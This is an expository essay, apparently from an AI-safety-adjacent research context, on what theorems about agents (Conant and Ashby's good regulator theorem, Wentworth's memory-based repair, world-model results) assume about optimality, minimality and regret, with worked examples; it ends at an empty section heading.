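# Minimality, Optimality and Bounded Regret in Theorems About Agents

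## What theorems about agents assume: minimality, optimality and bounded regret

Several theorems in decision theory, control theory and machine learning show that an agent that performs certain tasks well enough must have a certain structure. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a thermostat, an animal or a trained neural network. The best-known conclusion of this kind comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), which concludes that a controller that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it controls. In coherence theorems, the structure is a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes). In power-seeking theorems, it is a tendency to keep options open, and in more recent theorems, it is knowledge of causes or of how actions change the world.

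Such a result would let people infer something about the inside of an agent from its performance alone. Conant and Ashby hoped to give the study of the brain a theoretical basis. Some AI safety researchers hope to do the same for neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to interpret. How much people can infer depends on what "this well" and "these tasks" mean, and on whether the proof also requires the agent to be minimal, with no unnecessary parts.

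John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Selection Theorems* (2021) turned the search for these results into a research programme. A selection theorem, in his usage, describes which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, market competition or machine learning will favour across a broad class of environments. He describes these agents by their "type signature", a term borrowed from programming. It covers the data structures that represent an agent (such as a probability distribution), what passes between its parts and the environment, and how those abstract parts relate to the underlying physical system.

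The theorem itself need not mention selection. It may describe only the best policies, or most of them, in which case we must also assume that the selection process finds such policies. Wentworth wrote that neither the assumptions nor the type signature of the existing coherence theorems were "quite the right form for real-world agents". DragonGod, a commenter who admired the programme, objected in a review of *Selection Theorems* that the word "agent" is too narrow, since powerful systems such as base language models fit it poorly. Nayebi (2026) still uses the name "selection theorems" in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, for a set of results about memory and prediction.

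### Basic terms

Suppose a robot carries parcels to the top floor of a building, by lift or by stairs. Its *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that gives its action for each observation or history. "Lift for heavy parcels, stairs for light ones" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". The *environment* is everything the policy interacts with, here the building and its lift. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which the two take turns. The environment emits an observation, the policy updates its internal state and emits an action, and the environment changes in response.

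A *Markov decision process* is an environment described by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, if the robot takes the lift from the hall, it might reach the top floor with probability 0.8 and get stuck with probability 0.2. Theorems about agents with many goals often use a *controlled Markov process*, which is a Markov decision process without the reward.

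A *world model* is an estimate of how the environment changes in response to actions, so the robot's would include that 0.8. Others use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things people call world models, and adds that we can view even a policy as implicitly containing one.

*Expected utility* is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a delivery is worth 10 and a failure 0, taking the lift has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

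*Shannon entropy*, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the lift ride about 0.72 bits, and a certain outcome 0. Entropy doesn't depend on how good the outcomes are, so a lift that never arrives and one that always arrives both have an entropy of 0.

The *posterior* is the probability distribution over unknown facts given the evidence. Suppose the lift is broken one day in five, and a warning lamp lights on 90% of those days and on 10% of the others. Before the robot looks at the lamp, the probability that the lift is broken is 20%. If the lamp is lit, the posterior probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

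### How well the agent must perform

*Regret* is the gap between an agent's score and the best achievable score on the same task. If there is no lamp and climbing the stairs succeeds with probability 0.6, a robot that always climbs has a regret of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses a difference like this one, measured in expected utility. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a ratio, requiring the agent to succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. For the climbing robot, δ is 0.25, because 0.6 = 0.75 × 0.8.

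The choice between measuring regret as a difference and as a ratio matters most on hard tasks. If even the best policy succeeds only once in a hundred tries, a policy that always fails has a regret of just 0.01 as a difference, but 1, the maximum, as a ratio.

*Exact optimality* is the assumption that no available policy scores better on the stated objective, so regret is zero. This makes proofs easy, because one can assume the agent lacks the structure and reach a contradiction by showing that another policy would score even slightly better. If the theorem allows some regret, this argument works only if an agent without the structure would have more than the allowed regret.

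A *worst-case* bound limits the regret on every task in a set, while an *average* bound limits only the mean. If regret is measured as a ratio and tasks count equally, an agent that is perfect on 99 tasks and fails completely on one has a worst-case regret of 1 and an average regret of 0.01. A worst-case bound implies an average bound of the same size, but an average bound only limits how many tasks can have high regret, without identifying them. For example, if average regret is 0.04, at most 8% of the tasks can have a regret of 0.5 or more.

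Worst-case bounds are hard to satisfy. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any non-optimal deterministic policy that depends only on its goal and the present state, and any allowed failure rate below 100%, some long enough goal will break the bound. In experiments by Richens and colleagues, small trained agents did well on average but failed completely on some goals. Nayebi assumes only an average bound, but an average depends on how one weights the tasks, so the same agent can have low regret under one weighting and high regret under another.

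### What "minimal" can mean

An agent can perform perfectly and still have unnecessary parts. Several proofs rule these out with a word such as "simplest" or "minimal", which can mean at least four different requirements.

Conant and Ashby's minimality condition rules out only needless randomness. Their simplest optimal regulator responds to each event in the system with one fixed action, while another optimal regulator might choose at random among actions that all lead to the same result. They call optimal regulators that are not models "unnecessarily complex", but the only complexity they mean is this randomness. If the building had two identical lifts, a robot that tossed a coin to choose between them would be optimal but not minimal. An optimal robot that never chose at random would count as minimal even if it had an enormous rulebook.

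In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) considers a regulator that sees some data, keeps a summary, and acts later, when more data has arrived. The summary must hold as little information as possible while still allowing optimal action. A robot that remembers both the lamp and the colour of the caretaker's coat fails this test, unless the coat predicts something. Nayebi adds a similar condition for only one result, on when two agents must have matching memories. He needs it because an agent with low regret has to keep the distinctions that matter to its tasks, but can also keep as many others as it likes.

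A third demand is that the program that carries out the policy be short. Altair proposes a cap on its length rather than a strict minimum, because a very short program could not perform well. Program length does not determine how much information is stored. A program that records every observation takes a few lines of code and fills any memory, whereas working out a single remembered bit may take a very long program.

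The last sense, the simplest utility function, applies to an observer's description of the agent. Without some limit on the function, such a description is almost empty. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign a utility function and a world model even to a policy that picks every action at random. The easiest way is to give all outcomes the same utility, which makes every policy optimal. That constant function is also about as simple as a function can be, so simplicity cannot be the only requirement. The function must also rule out behaviour that the agent does not show. Whether a utility function can explain the agent's behaviour also depends on what the function takes as its input. A quite simple utility function over whole journeys can explain why a robot alternates between lift and stairs for variety, but no utility function over final positions can.

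Many researchers think that neural network training favours simple functions. That would support one of these theorems only if those functions were simple in the sense used in the proof.

### Which tasks, and which exceptions

The *task family* is the set of goals, games, rewards or environment changes on which a theorem requires good performance. Altair uses mazes to show why the family's breadth matters. In a maze without loops, a policy of following the left wall always reaches the end, so it gets a perfect score without a map or a plan. There are infinitely many such mazes, so a task family can be infinite and still be narrow. Wentworth gives a more exact condition. Whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, the family must contain at least one game in which the best play differs between them.

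A few well-chosen tasks can therefore be enough. Richens and colleagues state their theorem for all goals up to a certain length, but their proof uses only a small subset of them. Richens and Everitt make a much stronger assumption, that the agent decides well under every mixture of "local" interventions on the environment's variables. An intervention is a change imposed on a variable from outside, and a local one does not depend on the values of the other variables. In all these cases the conclusion covers only what the tasks test, and Nayebi remarks that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

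Richens and Everitt prove their result for almost all decision problems, and they give an example of one that it leaves out. In the example, utility is the agent's decision plus a random quantity Y with mean zero, and another variable X affects only how widely Y varies. Changing X therefore changes how much utility varies but not its average. The best decision stays the same, so observing an optimal agent cannot reveal the link from X to Y.

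Exceptions like this have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible parameters, just as a line takes up no area in a square. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would avoid them with probability one. But people who build environments don't choose parameters at random, and exact symmetries and zeros are common in designed systems. Being close to an exception also matters once the agent has some regret, because Richens and Everitt can then no longer detect weak causal links. The power-seeking theorems hold only for "most" reward functions, which allows a sizeable minority of exceptions, and a given agent's reward could be one of them.

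### Recoverable and represented models

Suppose the robot contains only a lookup table. Each row pairs a goal and a history with the best action, and an engineer with perfect knowledge of the building filled in every row. If there are finitely many goals and a limit on the number of steps, the table is finite and the robot is exactly optimal.

An outsider can now work out how reliable the lift is without riding in it. The outsider asks the robot to commit either to at most k successful rides in the next hundred or to more than k, and repeats this for different values of k. The robot picks "more" for low k and "at most" for high k, and it switches near k = 80, which implies a reliability of about 0.8. So the table, which reflects the engineer's knowledge of the building, contains a *recoverable* model, one that an outsider can compute from the agent's choices. A *represented* model would be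 encoded in the agent's own internal state, but the figure 0.8 appears in no row of the table and the robot never calculates with it.

Most of the theorems concern models that can be recovered from an agent. Richens and colleagues say they prove the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use". In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) treat a model as something an observer can read into a successful regulator. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, concedes that neither Conant and Ashby's theorem nor his own extension of it reveals anything by itself about internal structure. A theorem stated only in terms of an agent's inputs and outputs cannot be used to distinguish between agents that behave alike.

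To get further, a theorem must assume something about the agent's internal structure. Wentworth assumes that his regulator has a separate memory. Another option is to limit the length of the agent's program, and *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, also a forum post, calculates how short a program must be to rule out a lookup table. In the most compact table, where each question and each answer is an entry, an entry that occurs n times among T entries takes up log₂(T/n) bits. A table for a million queries needs about 42 million bits if every question and answer is different, but only about 24 million if there are four equally common answers. It is therefore harder to rule out a lookup table for agents with few actions. If the robot's whole program is shorter than the table would be and still gives the right answers, it is not a lookup table. It might still be a collection of rules of thumb, or a mixture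 of calculation and smaller tables.

### Dropping one assumption at a time

We can test what an assumption contributes by dropping it, keeping the others, and looking for an agent that meets the remaining conditions but lacks the structure. One such agent shows that the theorem needs the assumption. The wall-follower is an example when the tasks are limited to loop-free mazes. Richens and colleagues test their own theorem this way. They keep exact optimality but restrict the goals to those that concern only the next step, and prove that an optimal agent's policy then places no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

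Sometimes no counterexample exists, because the assumption was only a convenience. Nayebi drops both the worst-case bound and the requirement that the policy be deterministic, and still recovers an approximate world model. His conclusion is weaker, though, because he bounds the average error over all transitions rather than the error on each one. Establishing this result required a new proof, since failing to think of a counterexample would not have shown that none exists.

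The other assumptions have to stay fixed during the test because one can substitute for another. In his repair of the good regulator theorem, Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one optimal policy, then remarks that requiring the agent to store as little information as possible would also suffice. His conclusion therefore still holds if only the uniqueness assumption is dropped, but if both are dropped, the agent can act differently in two situations with identical posteriors.

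## Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. They used "regulator" to mean anything that keeps outcomes under control despite disturbances. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The system is the bird and the gun, the regulator is the events in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Engineers in 1970 regarded modeling the system as one option among many, and Conant and Ashby set out to prove that it was necessary.

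### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns a system's state S, a regulator's action R and an outcome Z. The state has a fixed probability distribution, and a fixed function ψ determines the outcome from the action and state, Z = ψ(R, S). A regulator is a conditional distribution p(R | S), which gives the probability of each action in each state. It is optimal if no other regulator achieves a lower outcome entropy H(Z).

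Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same system state with the same action. Its actions R are therefore a function of the system's states S, written R = h(S).

Their title claims more than this, because it covers every good regulator. The abstract covers only regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, but claims that these "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". An isomorphism is one-to-one, so it preserves every distinction between states, but the mapping h can send many or even all states to the same action.

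Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" was hard to define. They compared a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral with a subway map and with stranger cases, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They noted that one could make a claim like their title true "simply by adjusting the definitions". They then chose the mapping h as their definition and concluded that there was no longer any question whether the brain models its environment.

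Many later researchers relied on the title. Thobani gives examples from several fields in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. One group of psychologists cited the theorem as proof that the brain needs internal models, by which they meant representations that can simulate possible futures. A guide for new robotics students cited it to show that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

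### The proof

The proof begins with optimality. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, z₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the total probabilities of these outcomes across all states, and suppose p₁ is at least as large as p₂. Now let the regulator take the first action a little more often in that state and the second a little less, which moves a small probability Δ from z₂ to z₁. The only terms of the entropy that change are

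−(p₁ + Δ) log₂(p₁ + Δ) − (p₂ − Δ) log₂(p₂ − Δ).

As Δ grows, the entropy changes at the rate log₂[(p₂ − Δ) / (p₁ + Δ)], which is negative for every positive Δ. The entropy therefore falls, so the original regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator ever takes in a given state must then lead to the same outcome, which makes Z a function of S.

The regulator should favour the outcome that is more likely across all states, even if that outcome is less likely in the current state. As Wentworth notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the best action in one state can therefore depend on what the regulator does in other states. By contrast, an agent that sees the state and maximises expected utility can choose the best action for each state separately.

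The rest of the proof uses minimality, in the sense that the regulator has no needless randomness. An optimal regulator may choose at random among actions that lead to the same outcome. For each state, we can pick one of these actions and have the regulator always take it. The outcomes stay the same, so the new regulator is also optimal, and R is now a function of S. Conant and Ashby call this regulator the simplest. Thobani interprets "simplest" as having the lowest H(R | S), the average uncertainty about the action once we know the state. This quantity is zero exactly when R is a function of S.

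### A worked example

Suppose a building's climate control can either heat or cool for the day. Half the days are cold and half are hot. The table gives the resulting indoor temperature.

| Action | Cold day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 20°C | 35°C |
| Cool | 5°C | 20°C |

A regulator that heats on cold days and cools on hot ones always produces 20°C, so the outcome has an entropy of 0 bits. One that always heats produces 20°C half the time and 35°C the other half, for an entropy of 1 bit. One that tosses a coin each day to choose between heating and cooling gives an entropy of 1.5 bits.

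The building example also illustrates the first step of the proof. Suppose the regulator always cools on hot days but tosses a coin to decide whether to heat on cold ones. The building is then at 20°C on three quarters of days and at 5°C on the rest, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.81 bits. If the regulator heats on 90% of cold days, the entropy drops to about 0.29 bits, and if it heats on all of them, the entropy is zero.

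If we add a second heater with the same effect as the first, a regulator that tosses a coin on cold days to decide which heater to use still produces 20°C every day, so it is optimal. But its action is no longer a function of the weather, and H(R | S) is 0.5 bits, because the coin toss adds 1 bit of uncertainty on half the days. This regulator is a counterexample to the title if being a model means that R is a function of S. Replacing the coin with a fixed choice of heater gives the simplest regulator.

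### What optimality and minimality each contribute

If we keep optimality and drop minimality, Z is still a function of S, but R need not be, as the regulator with two heaters shows. Virgo and colleagues likewise criticize the 1970 paper for showing only that some good regulators are models.

The conclusion still holds if we drop optimality instead and ask only for the least possible randomness. A regulator that heats every day, whatever the weather, performs badly in the first building, but it never acts at random, so R is a function of S. The same is true of every deterministic regulator, so a regulator can be a model in the theorem's sense and still perform badly.

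The proof still uses optimality to show that a regulator never has to give up performance to get rid of randomness. Without this step, we couldn't rule out that every optimal regulator is random, as optimal players are in games such as rock paper scissors, where a predictable player loses. Since at least one optimal regulator is deterministic, the least random optimal regulators are deterministic almost by definition.

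Suppose we allow a little regret and accept any regulator whose outcome entropy is within 0.1 bits of the minimum. In the building with one heater, this includes a regulator that randomly cools by mistake on one cold day in forty, which gives an outcome entropy of about 0.097 bits. Neither its action nor the outcome is a function of the weather. The least random acceptable regulators are still deterministic, because the optimal deterministic regulator is also acceptable.

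Thobani also doubts that the least random regulator is the simplest in any practical sense, since a noise-free device can take more work to design than a noisy one. For example, a machine with loose parts may be easier to build than one that always moves in exactly the same way.

### When the model is a constant

The mapping h does not have to depend on the system at all. Suppose the same controller runs the heating in a deep cellar, where the weather matters only when the heating is on.

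| Action | Cold day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18°C | 20°C |
| Off | 12°C | 12°C |

Leaving the heating off every day gives an entropy of zero. Any other regulator produces at least two different temperatures, so this is the only optimal one. It is also as simple as possible, and it counts as a model of the weather because "off" is a constant function of the weather. But the controller's behavior gives no information about which days were cold.

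This result also arises when the regulator achieves the desired outcome, so it can't be blamed on the use of entropy, which may favour a cellar at 12°C that nobody wanted. In Thobani's own example, a golfer putts on ground that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees succeeds every time, and its angle is a function of the hole's position, but it doesn't model the position in any interesting sense. A putter that turned to face the hole would be equally successful and equally free of randomness, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

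How much an outsider can learn about S by watching R depends on the table ψ. For a deterministic regulator, the information that R carries about S equals H(R), the entropy of the actions. H(R) is 1 bit in the building with one heater, where the action reveals the weather exactly, and 0 bits in the cellar.

Even when S can be determined exactly from R, the regulator may not be a model in the ordinary sense. Wentworth points out that a regulator could copy the state of a complex system to its output and still count as a model of it. Such a regulator, which could be just a length of wire, would be isomorphic with the system, so even the stronger claim in the abstract would not guarantee anything we would normally call a model.

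The mapping h also differs from a world model. In this setting, the table ψ records what each action would lead to. The climate control has to heat on cold days and cool on hot ones, but it doesn't have to contain the figure of 35°C or any other estimate of what would happen if it did the opposite. Thobani argues that a real model makes predictions that represent variables in the system, and that the agent must be able to use these predictions to guide its behaviour. A regulator can be optimal and deterministic without making any predictions.

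### The regulator sees the system perfectly

The proof describes a regulator by p(R | S), so the regulator can respond differently to any two states, however similar. This amounts to assuming that the regulator has perfect information about the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits. If the regulator can see only the first five, the 1970 theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also wouldn't cover a hunter who can't judge the wind exactly.

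Without this assumption, an optimal regulator's action may not be a function of the state. Suppose the controller in the building with one heater relies on an outdoor sensor that reads cold days as hot, or hot days as cold, 10% of the time. Its best policy is to follow the sensor, which gives an outcome entropy of about 0.57 bits, compared with 1 bit if it always heats or always cools. This controller is optimal given its information and adds no randomness of its own, but it heats on some cold days and cools on others, so R is not a function of S.

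The assumption also removes most of what makes modelling useful. People usually build a model to work out something they can't observe directly, such as the position of an aircraft from a radar echo, but a regulator that has the full state has nothing to work out. Wentworth's repair of the theorem therefore separates the system's state from the data the regulator receives.

### Low entropy is not success

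By Conant and Ashby's criterion, a thermostat that held a living room at 350°F (about 177°C) would be a better regulator than one that kept it between 19°C and 25°C, with each of the seven whole-degree temperatures equally likely. The first would have an outcome entropy close to zero, and the second would have an entropy of about 2.8 bits.

The criterion also depends on how finely we classify outcomes. Suppose we record only whether the building with one heater is "comfortable" or "uncomfortable". A regulator that cools on cold days and heats on hot ones now produces outcomes with zero entropy, because the building is always uncomfortable, so it ties with the regulator that is always right. Conant and Ashby set such ties aside by assuming that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. They did this to simplify the proof, but the proof doesn't need the assumption because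 it works for each optimal regulator separately.

In their defence, Conant and Ashby were open about the choice. They first defined a good regulator as one that always keeps the outcome inside a set G of good outcomes. They then mentioned two alternative criteria, small average error and low entropy, and chose entropy because it also applies to outcomes that we can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that they may have seen confining the outcome to a narrow range as the hard part of regulation, and the location of that range as more a matter of choice. This is reasonable for a thermostat with a dial, but not for the cellar, where the temperature can be perfectly steady only at 12°C.

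Another reply builds the goal into the outcome by attaching extra coin flips to each bad result, so that worse results have more entropy. The total entropy is then H(Z) plus the average number of flips. With enough flips the second term dominates, and minimising entropy comes close to maximising expected utility. But the flips make the outcome random even when R and S are both fixed, and the 1970 proof doesn't allow that.

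A simpler remedy is to replace entropy with the earlier goal of keeping the outcome in the set G. If some regulator always does this, then every state has at least one action that leads to an outcome in G. Picking one such action for each state gives a good regulator whose action is a function of the state, so we can still prove much the same result. The objection is a good reason to doubt that Conant and Ashby's optimal regulators are "good", but fixing the problem does not make them better models.

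### Real thermostats use feedback

An ordinary room thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome it controls, and switches the heating on or off. It doesn't measure the weather or any other outside disturbance. Influence therefore runs in a loop, from Z to R and back to Z, whereas in the proof it runs only from S to R and from both of them to Z. Most practical control systems also sense the variable they control, so this objection would put them outside the theorem. The theorem would still cover some devices that never check their results, such as a heater controlled only by the outdoor temperature.

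Conant and Ashby called feedback "error-controlled regulation", and described it as "primitive and demonstrably inferior". In their example, a cow's brain makes its muscles and liver generate more heat when its blood cools. This mechanism can't keep the blood's temperature perfectly constant, because the temperature must fall before the brain responds. But nerves in the cow's skin also detect cold air, so its body can usually respond before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby focused on this second kind of regulation, although they thought much of their argument applied to both.

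Engineers rely heavily on feedback because it reduces the information a system needs, although it leaves some variation in the outcome. Without feedback, a heating system would need data on the outdoor temperature, how fast the walls lose heat, the heater's power and how many people are in the room, none of which it needs if it has a thermometer.

In online discussions of the theorem, some defenders reply that we can unroll the loop in time. S is the temperature of the room now, R is the heater's setting, and Z is the temperature a moment later, which becomes the next S. No variable affects itself within a single step, so each step has the one-way form the proof requires. Critics answer that time is continuous and a thermostat has no natural time step, so unrolling only hides the loop. Defenders respond that we can make the steps as short as we like, and that heat takes a while to reach the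 sensor anyway.

Unrolling is a legitimate way to describe a thermostat, but the theorem still doesn't cover the whole loop. The proof keeps the probabilities of the states fixed while it adjusts the regulator. In a loop, the heater's current setting affects later temperatures, so changing the regulator also changes how often each state occurs. Conant and Ashby allow these probabilities to drift slowly, in which case the mapping h has to change with them, but they don't consider changes that the regulator causes. The weather also affects the next temperature, so Z is not a function of R and S unless S includes the weather, which the thermostat can't observe.

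Many thermostats don't even satisfy the conclusion if S is the room temperature alone. Suppose one turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. At 20°C the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. We can make R a function of S by including the heater's previous setting in S. But the conclusion is then only that the thermostat always does the same thing in the same circumstances, which is true of any deterministic device.

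Virgo and colleagues build the feedback loop into their definition of regulation. They replace low entropy with a set of good states, such as temperatures between 19°C and 25°C, and call an agent a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which the state stays in that set forever. Their theorem covers every good regulator in this sense, but it uses a different notion of model and allows the model to be trivial.

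## Wentworth's repair: a regulator with limited memory and many tasks

Conant and Ashby's regulator has access to the whole state of the system. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth first gives the regulator only partial data, then requires it to pass information from that data through a memory. The first change leads to a result about the regulator's behaviour, and adding the memory lets him draw a conclusion about what it stores.

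### Acting on partial data

Let X be the data that the regulator receives and S the state of the system, which X may reveal only in part. The regulator takes an action R, and the action and the state together produce an outcome Z. Wentworth measures success by expected utility instead of entropy. After input x, the expected utility of action r is

Σ P(s | x) P(z | r, s) u(z), summed over all states s and outcomes z.

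The input appears only in the posterior P(s | x), so two inputs with the same posterior have the same best actions. If the regulator never varies its action needlessly, its action is a function of the posterior. This result covers the climate control with the faulty outdoor sensor, a case the 1970 theorem leaves out. A reading of "cold" means a 90% chance of a cold day, and that probability determines the action.

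Wentworth's condition that a regulator never vary its action needlessly is stronger than Conant and Ashby's, which rules out only randomness. A robot that takes the left of two identical lifts on Mondays and the right one on Tuesdays is completely predictable, but it fails Wentworth's condition.

Wentworth wasn't sure whether the result also holds for regulators that minimise entropy, because their best action for one input can depend on what they do for other inputs. In January 2025 Harwood proved that it does, even when the action and the state don't fully determine the outcome.

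His proof relies on the fact that mixing distributions never lowers entropy below the average of their entropies. Suppose that after input x the regulator takes action a with probability λ and action b otherwise. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took a after x, with the rest of its policy unchanged, and let B be the same for b. The actual distribution is λA + (1 − λ)B, and

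H(λA + (1 − λ)B) ≥ λH(A) + (1 − λ)H(B),

with equality only if A and B are the same. If they differ, always taking one of the two actions gives a strictly lower entropy. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between actions that lead to the same distribution of outcomes, and minimality rules out that remaining randomness. Much the same argument works for two inputs with the same posterior. A regulator that takes a after one and b after the other gets a mixture of what it would get from a after both and from b after both.

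A commenter asked Harwood for a practical example and listed several ways in which the set-up differs from a real control system. Harwood called it a toy model and doubted that any practical example would meet all the objections. His version does address one of them by allowing influences that the regulator can't observe to affect the outcome. He also defended low entropy as one component of success. For example, if two thermostats both average 25°C, the one with the narrower spread of temperatures is better.

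### The theorem with a memory

In the full version, the regulator receives data X, stores a summary M and loses access to X. Later it receives more data, Y, and chooses its action based on M and Y. Wentworth describes Y as determining which game the regulator will play, because the outcome now depends on Y as well as on the action and the state S. In his formulas, Y is independent of X and S, so it gives no information about the system.

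The theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator plays optimally, which means that it maximises expected utility.
- Information arrives in two rounds, and the regulator has to store what it needs from X until Y arrives.
- M contains as little information as optimal play allows.
- The set of games is rich. Whenever two inputs lead to different posteriors, at least one possible value of Y sets a game in which the best play differs between them.

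Under these conditions, two inputs produce the same memory exactly when they produce the same posterior:

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

### A worked example

Suppose a device looks at the evening sky and bets on rain the next morning. S is whether it rains, and X is the sky the device sees, which is one of four equally likely skies. In the morning someone offers the device a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The price, Y, is 0.5 or 0.8 with equal probability. The device should buy the ticket if the probability of rain is higher than the price.

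| Evening sky | Probability of rain | Ticket at 0.5 | Ticket at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.2 | Decline | Decline |
| Hazy | 0.2 | Decline | Decline |
| Cloudy | 0.7 | Buy | Decline |
| Black | 0.9 | Buy | Buy |

If every ticket cost 0.5, the device would need only two memory states, one for clear or hazy skies and one for cloudy or black ones. The ticket at 0.8 forces it to distinguish cloudy from black, so it needs three states. These states have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. A device that records which of the four skies it saw uses 2 bits and makes the same bets.

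These two prices make the set of games rich, because one price lies in each gap between the three posteriors. Similarly, n different posteriors for a yes-or-no question need at most n − 1 well-chosen prices. Suitable games also exist for more complicated systems, because two different posteriors must disagree about the probability of some state. A ticket that pays out in that state, priced between the two probabilities, is worth buying under only one of the two posteriors.

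### The proof

To see why M must separate different posteriors, suppose two inputs have different posteriors but produce the same memory. The regulator then plays every game the same way after both. Since the set of games is rich, some game has no way of playing that is best under both posteriors, so the regulator plays it suboptimally after at least one of the inputs. That input and that game both occur with positive probability, so the regulator's expected utility is below the maximum, which contradicts optimality.

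The proof requires that no single action be best under both posteriors. A ticket priced at exactly 0.7 would not separate cloudy from black skies, because buying and declining are then equally good after a cloudy sky, and a device that bought after both would lose nothing. With this requirement, the proof doesn't need Wentworth's simplifying assumption that there is only one optimal policy.

The other direction follows from minimality. Suppose M uses two different states for the same posterior. Each state stands for only that posterior, so the same strategy is best after both, and the regulator can merge them without loss. If the states have probabilities p and q, merging them lowers the entropy of M by (p + q) times the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p / (p + q), so a memory that keeps them apart is not minimal. For the clear and hazy skies, the reduction is 1/2 × 1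 = 0.5 bits, from 2 bits to 1.5.

"As little information as possible" can mean the lowest entropy H(M), the fewest memory states, or the lowest mutual information I(X; M), which measures how much M reveals about X. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) notes that I(X; M) is at most H(M), which is at most the logarithm of the number of states. In the rain example, the three-state memory is the smallest by all three measures. Its mutual information and entropy are both 1.5 bits, and the logarithm of its number of states is about 1.58 bits.

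The choice of measure matters if the memory can be random. Suppose the device tosses a coin after a clear or hazy sky and stores one of two labels accordingly. It now has four equally likely labels, so H(M) is 2 bits, but I(X; M) is still 1.5 bits because the coin toss is unrelated to the sky. This memory would still be minimal as measured by mutual information, even though two of its labels stand for the same posterior. We have to minimise entropy or the number of states, or rule out random memories, to get the exact one-to-one match between labels and posteriors.

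### How much of the theorem is new

In statistics, M is a minimal sufficient statistic. A summary of X is sufficient for S if X gives no further information about S once we know the summary, and it is minimal if we can compute it from any other sufficient summary. As *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, the definition requires minimality because X itself is trivially sufficient. In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) find the smallest summary by merging two inputs exactly when they give the same conditional distribution of S.

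Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, calculates the exact amount of excess information in M. It is I(M; X | posterior), the information M carries about X beyond what the posterior carries, and it adds nothing to M's information about S. For the device that stores the sky itself, the excess is the 0.5 bits used to distinguish clear from hazy.

A forum reply, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, dismisses the theorem as a corollary of the known fact that the posterior is the smallest summary that keeps all the relevant information. Wentworth commented that he "at least somewhat" agreed. The criticism is fair for the minimality half of the proof. The other half shows that the regulator must keep the posterior to succeed at the games, without assuming that the regulator is trying to predict S.

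That half also has a precedent in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), where the statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is at least as useful as another. He proved that a memory M is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when we can produce the other from M by further processing, possibly with added noise. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), another forum post, extends this ordering to Wentworth's set-up and shows that the posterior gives the smallest memory that no other can beat. But Blackwell's ordering compares only usefulness. As Armstrong points out, two equally useful memories can need different numbers of bits, so minimality remains a separate assumption.

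### Where the posterior is

Wentworth concluded that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". *Natural Abstraction* objects that M only has to group inputs the same way the posterior does. Suppose the four probabilities of rain were 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.95. The same three memory states would still be optimal, so someone who saw only M couldn't tell the two climates apart.

The probabilities affect the rule that turns M and Y into an action. With prices of 0.5 and 0.8, the device's choices show only whether the probability is below 0.5, between the two prices, or above 0.8. If we could offer it tickets at every price, the price at which it stopped buying would reveal the posterior exactly. The memory and the policy together therefore determine the posterior, as *Natural Abstraction* also concludes. As with the parcel robot's lookup table, the designer may have built the probabilities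 into the policy in advance.

The objection is correct, and it means "model" has a weaker sense here. M is inside the regulator and represents which of the possible posteriors applies, and the 1970 theorem establishes nothing like that. But M need not contain any probabilities, and it may come from a lookup table that assigns a label to each sky. M also estimates the system's state, whereas a world model estimates how the environment responds to actions. To play well, the regulator needs information about those responses, but the theorem doesn't require M to contain it.

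### Dropping each condition

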